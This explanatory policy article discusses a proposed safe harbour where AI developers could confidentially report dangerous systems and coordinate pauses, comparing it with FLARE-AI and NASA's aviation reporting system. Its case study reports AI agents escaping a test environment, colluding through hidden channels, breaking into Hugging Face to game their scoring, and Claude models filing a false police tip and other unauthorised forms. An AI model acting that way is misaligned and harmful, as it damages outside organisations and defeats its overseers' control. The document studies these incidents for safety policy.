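# A safe harbour where AI developers can report dangerous systems and pause work

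## What a safe harbour for AI developers would do

A safe harbour for AI developers is a proposed institution, ideally international, that a company could turn to when it finds that one of its AI systems may be dangerous. The company could ask for advice in confidence, report the danger without being punished for reporting it, and pause its work without simply letting rivals get ahead. The proposal is mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of December 2026, no institution performs all three functions for them.

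In law, a safe harbour is a rule that spares people a penalty if they meet stated conditions. In AI, the term covers any rule or institution that protects those who disclose a problem from some or all of the penalties that could follow. Customers and competitors can impose these penalties, as well as courts.

Interest in such arrangements grew sharply in 2026. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set a pace for the whole field. They asked the US government to help build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

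### Three functions

The first function of a safe harbour is to give developers confidential advice. A developer with a worrying finding would take it to competent outsiders before deciding what to do, much as doctors might consult another hospital about a strange case. A body that heard from several developers could also judge whether the finding was a fluke or part of a pattern.

Protected reporting goes further, because the developer puts the problem on record with the organisation that receives reports, called the receiving body. The two protections that matter here are immunity and privilege. Immunity is a promise not to penalise a reported act, whether or not it turns out to be a violation. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps the report itself from being used in court.

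The third function is to support a pause. The safe harbour would help a developer stop specified work and, if the danger is general, help other developers stop too. A coordinated pause is one in which several developers stop under shared conditions. Someone has to decide which work stops, check that it has stopped, and decide when it can resume.

The three functions are hard to combine. Advice works best when almost nobody knows about it, but a rival is unlikely to stop work without being told why. An institution that did all three would need to tell competitors enough to act on while protecting the company that came forward.

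### A dangerous finding, and the options today

Suppose a company's testers find that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks with almost no human help. In a similar real case, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their companies could safely release some internal models, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*.

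The finding in the example is a hazard, a condition that could lead to an incident. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. No incident has occurred yet, nor has a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The distinction matters because the reporting duties that the European Union and California have adopted apply to incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026).

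The company still has choices. It could say nothing and work on safeguards. It could release the model with extra restrictions, as several companies did in 2025 when testing could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It could give access only to a few vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It could also show the model to the government. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that allows officials 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful models before release, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. Such a review helps a company that plans to release its model more than one that doubts whether it should continue training.

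Outside evaluators are another possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed his company to giving a team of them ongoing, employee-like access, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers. A developer could also pause its work, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when it temporarily stopped training models after its AI agents had broken into outside companies.

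None of these steps gives rivals a reason to stop too, and most come with no promise about how others may use the information afterwards. The 2023 proposal *Coordinated Pausing* already started from this gap, noting that it was unclear what developers should do once a test found a dangerous capability.

### Four obstacles

A written warning that a model is dangerous is also evidence that the company knew of the danger. If the model later causes harm, an injured party can cite the warning, and a regulator can base a fine on it. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and distinguished between systems for learning from accidents and systems for holding someone responsible. Few do both, because the prospect of fines discourages the voluntary reports that learning depends on.

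Legislators have proposed legal protection for companies that accept outside testing or publish safety reports, which is different from protecting a company that privately admits something has gone wrong. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a California bill, SB 813, that would have set up voluntary testing by independent panels and given some legal protection to the companies that took part. The bill stalled that year. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, SB 3444, would limit a company's liability for catastrophic harm if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports.

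The next difficulty is that reporting may expose secrets. To explain why its model is dangerous, the company in the example may have to reveal how it trained the model, which would interest competitors, and where the safeguards fail, which would interest attackers. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential to learning, but sharing security weaknesses carries its own risks. A report on a model that can break into networks would involve both kinds of information.

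Fear of bad publicity can also discourage developers from reporting dangerous systems. Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards stock-market listings in 2026, although OpenAI postponed its listing while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company about to sell shares has reason to avoid headlines about a model it cannot control. Companies that warn about risks can also be accused of self-interest. When Anthropic called for a global option to pause, critics in the industry and the White House called its warnings a strategy for slowing rivals, The New Indian Express reported.

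The last obstacle is that rivals keep going. This is a collective action problem: the group would do better if everyone held back, but each member does better by carrying on. Axios likened it to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory. Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and A would most like B to pause alone, followed by both pausing, then neither pausing, and last A pausing alone. A then does better by continuing whatever B does, because it takes the lead if B pauses and avoids falling behind if B continues. If B has the same preferences about A, neither pauses, although both would have preferred a joint pause to a race.

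That ranking is an assumption and may be wrong. If A fears a catastrophe enough to prefer a joint pause even to a lead of its own, it will stop as long as it trusts B to stop. The problem is then one of assurance, and a body that could verify who had actually stopped would be enough. If A would still rather lead, somebody would also have to penalise developers that carry on. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, which fits a preference for a joint pause, but a company that hoped the others would go first would say the same.

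Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition, might prevent even willing companies from agreeing to pause.

### Four questions for every arrangement

Existing arrangements in aviation, nuclear power and AI each do part of what a safe harbour would do. They can be compared on four points, including legal status and incentives. Legal status covers whether the arrangement rests on a statute, a contract or custom, whether reporting is compulsory, and what immunity or privilege the arrangement provides. Incentives are what a developer gains by reporting and what it risks by staying silent. For example, immunity from a small fine will not persuade a company to report if it fears losing its lead.

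Wei and Heim distinguish between open reports, confidential reports, where only certain people know the reporter's identity, and anonymous reports. A confidential report can be shared with others after de-identification, which removes details that would show who made it. De-identification will be harder in AI than in most industries, because there are so few frontier developers that a description of the model may reveal who owns it.

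To be credible, the receiving body must convince developers that it will keep its word and everyone else that it will not cover for them. Wei and Heim found that agencies without the power to punish tend to win more trust from the people who report to them. Their model case is aviation, where NASA runs the voluntary reporting system instead of the aviation regulator. It is much less certain that such an agency could also persuade a competitor to stop work.

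### Companies, employees and outside researchers

The answers depend on who is reporting. A company that reports on its own system faces all four obstacles just described. An employee who takes a concern to someone with more authority or independence may be acting against the company's wishes, and mainly fears losing their job. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in a product already on sale has no company secrets to protect or rivals to worry about, but may be sued or have their account closed.

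Protection for outside researchers and protection for AI developers have to come from different sources. A company can protect an outside researcher by promising not to sue, but it cannot grant itself immunity from regulators or injured customers, and its promises will not make competitors wait.

In AI policy, "safe harbour" often means protection for outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies' terms of service deterred outsiders from running the tests that reveal flaws, such as attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It reported account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator was plagiarising.

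Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Under the proposed technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Most importantly, the company would not be the only judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

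The proposal had at least some effect, since OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some academic safety research after reading an early draft. Its reach was limited, because a company can waive its own civil claims but not the criminal law, and because the proposal dealt with models already released to the public. A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) told policymakers in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection.

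Progress since then has been voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Firms that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to refrain from legal action, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. It covers only systems that the adopting firm owns or controls. The disclosure project disclose.io reviewed ten state AI bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found that none included a safe harbour for outside researchers. Where the bills mention good faith, the term applies to developers' own statements or to employees who blow the whistle.

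### FLARE-AI

Researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need to know where to send a report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), written by many of the same people, proposed standard report forms and a central office to route reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues presented a working version in *FLARE-AI* (short for "Flaw Reporting for AI") in the summer of 2026.

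A comparison of 12 existing reporting systems found that only three accepted anonymous reports and that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. It found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs such material to the proper authorities instead of accepting it. The answers determine which further questions appear. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The system then produces a report that other software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that could receive it. The reporter can send it to them or just download it.

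One route sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearing house for software flaws. Specialists there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations were receiving reports directly (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers had helped improve the form by testing early prototypes on flaws they had already found, but nobody had yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

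FLARE-AI suits outsiders well because it keeps no central store of reports, so reporters control where their information goes. It offers little to a frontier developer with a dangerous unreleased model. Longpre and colleagues built the system for deployed models and do not present it as a way to meet legal reporting duties, and they still list safe harbour protections among the things researchers need. If a developer reported its own model, the suggested recipients would presumably include the developer itself.

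## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: disclosure and a pause without a safe harbour

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack a real company.

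OpenAI disclosed its role, invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour, and paused part of its training. It had no promise of immunity, no legal privilege for what it wrote, and no assurance that rivals would wait. The case therefore gives some evidence of what a frontier developer will do without a safe harbour, and of what happens to it afterwards.

### From the first warning to disclosure

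The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the technical report OpenAI published alongside it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to a hacking test. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
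| 5–7 July | After agents crash an internal service, OpenAI takes it offline, tells the supplier about a flaw in the software, and restarts the tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals agents at work inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI starts shutting down the tests. |
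| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face. The two companies connect their investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. By the time it disclosed the attack publicly, it had reported it to law enforcement but still did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI caught its agents eight days after the break-in began, and only because they had also attacked its own network. It told Hugging Face about the agents' role in the breach before telling anyone else outside the company.

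OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, but it could not easily have kept quiet. Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server and might soon have traced the attack without help. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a developer would voluntarily report an incident nobody else could trace.

OpenAI had also missed chances to stop the agents earlier. Staff on call on 27 June knew that agents were passing messages through an internal service and using it to move around the network. The leaders who handled the crash a week later did not realise how significant those messages were. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

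Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone held back for fear of punishment. The failure was in escalation, meaning taking a concern beyond the team where it arose to someone with more authority or independence. Immunity from outside penalties would not have fixed it. OpenAI changed its internal rules to clarify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

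### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let three outside researchers into its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

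Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that they had probably missed some of the resulting errors.

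OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, choosing dates that left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on its own network. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the breach or what it planned to change. METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they do not settle whether OpenAI's staff should have acted sooner.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but not a general description of the terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

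The researchers wrote in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. A safe harbour could settle in advance what investigators may publish. In this case, the researchers had to negotiate that with the company they were examining, and they had an interest in being invited back.

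### The training pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the breach the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release.

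Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, well after the two weeks were over.

The breach was one of two reasons for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the level of hacking ability classed as "Critical" in OpenAI's safety policy. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI might have paused some training even without the breach.

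OpenAI did not say who made the decision. It had said in July that it was briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls, but it did not say whether the committee ordered the pause or had to approve ending it. It also did not mention any outside body with a role in ordering or ending the pause.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the suspended work item by item and let each part resume once it met stricter security rules. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted further evidence that its models behaved as intended. It described the new safeguards in some detail but gave no threshold that an outsider could use to check whether work had resumed too early.

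Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not stopping for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time, and that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted.

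OpenAI paused without requiring other developers to do the same. Anthropic also paused some training that summer after incidents with its models, and required the teams it had reassigned to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The two pauses were not coordinated, since the companies had no shared conditions and no way to check on each other. They show that a developer will sometimes accept a short, partial halt on its own. A long halt would be much harder to accept, and in February Anthropic had already withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control.

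### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start checking its own records two days later, on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

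The cause differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

More disclosures came over the next two months. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Google also disclosed an incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that Anthropic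 had widened its search to 481 million records and raised its count to four. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

On 9 October Anthropic published another report, on less serious cases. Its models had submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and accessed public data that normally costs money, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. One test model sent 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

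The case that drew the most attention was a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it wrote in a form that it might have information and had seen someone matching "the description", although the page described no suspect. The site marked the tip as spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

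Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. Legal protection for reports might have shortened the nine days, but discovering the tip sooner would have required better monitoring or an earlier search.

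Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed, some at their own request. Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Philadelphia police identified themselves in a press release the same day the report came out. A developer that promises to keep its own report confidential cannot promise that the people its model has affected will do the same.

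### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Within days of the breach, on 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example of why it was needed, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In October, on the day of Anthropic's report, the White House said that AI companies must notify those affected by security incidents and fix the problems, but it named no penalty for failing to do so, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force on AI, later said that developers are responsible when their products hack websites and that the task force was considering compulsory reporting, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported.

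The first lawsuit came on 29 September, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's development practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

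Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and its chief executive had said he believed OpenAI meant no harm. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST argues that it was itself harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the breach to regulators and the public. The court may reject that argument, but if it doesn't, the victim's forgiveness will offer a developer little protection, since others could sue over the same incident.

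European regulators took longer. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), which cited Euronews. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

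A broader lawsuit followed on 12 November, when Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, the Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Privilege for confidential reports would not have kept those warnings out of court, because the leaders had made them publicly.

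### Costs of the breach and costs of disclosing it

One way to tell the two apart is to ask which costs OpenAI would have faced if nobody outside the company had found out. It would still have had to investigate and rebuild the damaged systems. Experts told Fortune that the investigation had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. If OpenAI took the danger seriously, it would also have paid for closer monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

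The motive for the pause is harder to determine. OpenAI gave safety reasons, which would have applied even if the breach had stayed secret, but a company under public scrutiny also has a reason to be seen to act.

Disclosure brought the political attention and much of the legal risk. OpenAI's potential liability comes from the breach itself, but its disclosures made it easier for others to sue. LASST alleges in its complaint that roughly 700 agents took part, the same figure METR had published a month earlier after OpenAI gave it access to the records.

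A safe harbour would ideally remove only the extra penalty for coming forward. If it also spared developers the cost of repairing the damage or compensating victims, they would have less reason to prevent future breaches.

### Would the next developer come forward?

The record up to October does not support the view that these consequences will teach developers to keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed its first incidents after watching the reaction to OpenAI's, and it published its October report ten days after LASST had sued. It had some reason to expect credit for disclosing, since it could say that it had found its July incidents through its own search and that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

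But the more serious legal threats, the November lawsuit and the plan for formal EU investigations, came too late to have influenced any of these disclosures. No one can count the incidents that companies found and never mentioned, either.

The opposite reading is that public pressure worked well enough without any protection. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, and a month later they had a full technical report. But OpenAI (2026) had already promised in its first statement to share more, so pressure may have affected the timing and detail of the disclosure more than the decision to make it. Anthropic's July review is better evidence for this view, because the organisations Anthropic had harmed were unaware of the harm, and a rival's public example was enough to start the search.

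Most of these disclosures concerned incidents that had already affected somebody outside the company. When a model has a dangerous ability but has not yet used it, there is no victim to complain. OpenAI did voluntarily disclose one such ability in August, when it told the US government that it would delay Astra because the model was good at hacking. This was fairly easy to admit because it also advertised how capable the model was. A company would look worse if it admitted that its safeguards do not work.

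Public pressure also came too late to prevent the breach. When OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, Anthropic's records from April already contained unread evidence of a similar problem. A confidential warning from OpenAI could have prompted Anthropic to look two months earlier, but only if someone at OpenAI had understood that the behaviour warranted a warning.

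## NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers report mistakes and hazards to NASA in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system and promises leniency to people who use it. NASA normally keeps their names from the FAA. Wei and Heim treat ASRS as the model for voluntary reporting but are unsure whether it would suit AI.

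### The crash of TWA flight 514

ASRS exists because a warning did not pass from one airline to another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots reported it to a new programme inside United that accepted anonymous reports. United's other pilots and the FAA heard about the danger, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), but there was no established way to warn crews at other airlines.

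The United pilots had spoken up, and their employer had not suppressed their report. AI developers had a similar problem in 2026, when Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI made a public announcement.

The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 but soon concluded that it should not receive the reports itself. It recognised that its enforcement role would make people less likely to trust the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. NASA understood aviation but had no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA opened ASRS on 15 April 1976.

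### From report to public database

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, reported to ASRS that he had briefly flown through the corner of controlled airspace in California without permission. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. The mistake did no harm, but another pilot could easily make it in worse conditions. Accascina described the report in *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article comparing ASRS with SAFE, a proposed exchange for AI safety findings.

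A pilot in that position fills in a form, almost always online, which takes about half an hour. To qualify for immunity, the pilot must send it within 10 days of the violation or of when he or she learned, or should have learned, about it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine the reports into one record. They can phone the reporter to clarify details.

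Reporters write their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts then remove any other details that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules, states that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

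For a short period, NASA still knows who filed a report. The FAA's earlier *Advisory Circular 00-46D* stated that NASA would normally remove identities within 72 hours, but the current version calls only for timely removal.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and puts selected reports, without names, in a public database. Accascina argues that AI needs the same combination of confidential reports and public lessons.

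### The terms of the immunity

The FAA makes two promises, only one of which has the force of law. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* prohibits the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from it, to take enforcement action, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

The other promise is in the circular, and applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. The FAA can still investigate and record a finding that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

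- the pilot broke the rules by accident;
- the case involves no crime or accident, and does not suggest that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent;
- no FAA enforcement case has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within the 10-day limit.

This second promise is valuable because the FAA usually does have another source, according to Air Facts Journal. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* says it is also why many pilots file. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but after a recorded violation they cannot get another waiver for five years.

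The protections exclude crimes and accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with the reporter's name still attached. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. A reporting system for AI with the same exclusions could have protected OpenAI's staff if they had reported agents reaching the internet in May 2026. It would probably not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, which harmed another company and led to a lawsuit under a computer crime law.

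The circular states that it does not have the force of law, so the waiver of penalties is easier to withdraw than the ban on using reports. When the FAA moved to cut back the immunity in 1979, the industry protested and Congress held hearings.

Neither promise creates a privilege that would keep a report out of a private lawsuit. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on the programme, says the agency can withhold reporters' names from people who request government records. Reporters get more practical protection from NASA returning the strip and destroying the original, after which it has little left for a court to demand.

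Other countries have adopted similar protections. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, covers voluntary reporting in Annex 19 to its founding convention and tells member states to protect the information they collect. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation workers to report certain events within 72 hours and encourages voluntary reports of others. It bars governments from bringing proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies. It also bars employers from punishing staff for what they report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

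The European rule protects a pilot less than the American waiver does when the pilot's mistake also showed up on radar. The difference would matter less for an AI developer, because the developer is often the only one that knows about a problem with an unreleased model. In that case, a promise not to use the report would cover most of the evidence a regulator could act on.

### Evidence from 2.3 million reports

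ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The system costs about $3 million a year to run.

Most reports now reach ASRS through airlines. In its 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100, or about 85%, from their own reporting systems. The people who wrote those reports have already told their employer, so ASRS serves less to protect them from the company than to share their warning with the rest of the industry, which the United pilots had no way to do in 1974.

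It is hard to show that ASRS prevents accidents, partly because better aircraft, training and traffic control have made flying safer since it began. NASA credits the system with contributing to several safety measures, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical stages of flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how dangerous flying is, because it also depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel. NASA does not check whether individual reports are accurate, and the FAA warns that some reporters may be trying to reduce their own blame. The agency advises against using the data to measure trends, though it considers them very useful for finding hazards.

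Flight recorders give some idea of how much voluntary reporting misses. *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots’ reporting rate*, by Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, examined 123,140 flights by a large European airline between 2019 and 2021. The recorders picked up 3,702 events in which an aircraft went outside its normal limits, but pilots filed a safety report with the airline for only 398 of them, about 11%.

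Some types of event were much more likely to go unreported than others. Pilots reported 54% of events linked to a possible mid-air collision, but only 4% of those linked to running off a runway, although the runway events were the most severe on average. Part of the gap arose because pilots had to report some of the collision warnings. Nichanian and colleagues also suggest that pilots recognise outside threats, such as another aircraft, more readily than problems with their own flying.

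The percentages come from reports to an airline, not to NASA, so they may not apply to ASRS. But *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, an analysis of 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots, also found that the number of reports depended on the type of error. The reports offered especially few opportunities to learn about poor decisions by pilots. If AI developers behave similarly, they will report a flaw in a supplier's software more readily than their own bad decision to keep a test running.

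Airlines can partly correct for this because the recorders run whether or not anyone files a report. To encourage airlines to analyse the recordings, a Department of Transportation rule bars the FAA from using data from approved monitoring programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts. In return, the airlines give the FAA combined data on safety trends. AI developers also keep detailed records of what their models do. Anthropic's search of its own records suggests that a safe harbour should protect and reward searches as well as reports.

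An attempt to copy ASRS for railways was much less successful. NASA also runs the railway system and removes reporters' identities, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads had joined, according to Wei and Heim. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The system depends on agreements between the companies and their regulator, so workers at railroads that had not joined could not use it, however much they trusted NASA. A safe harbour for AI would face the same problem if developers had to join before their staff could report.

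### Disclosure by companies

ASRS protects individuals. An airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can instead use the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which is a closer parallel to an AI developer reporting its own model.

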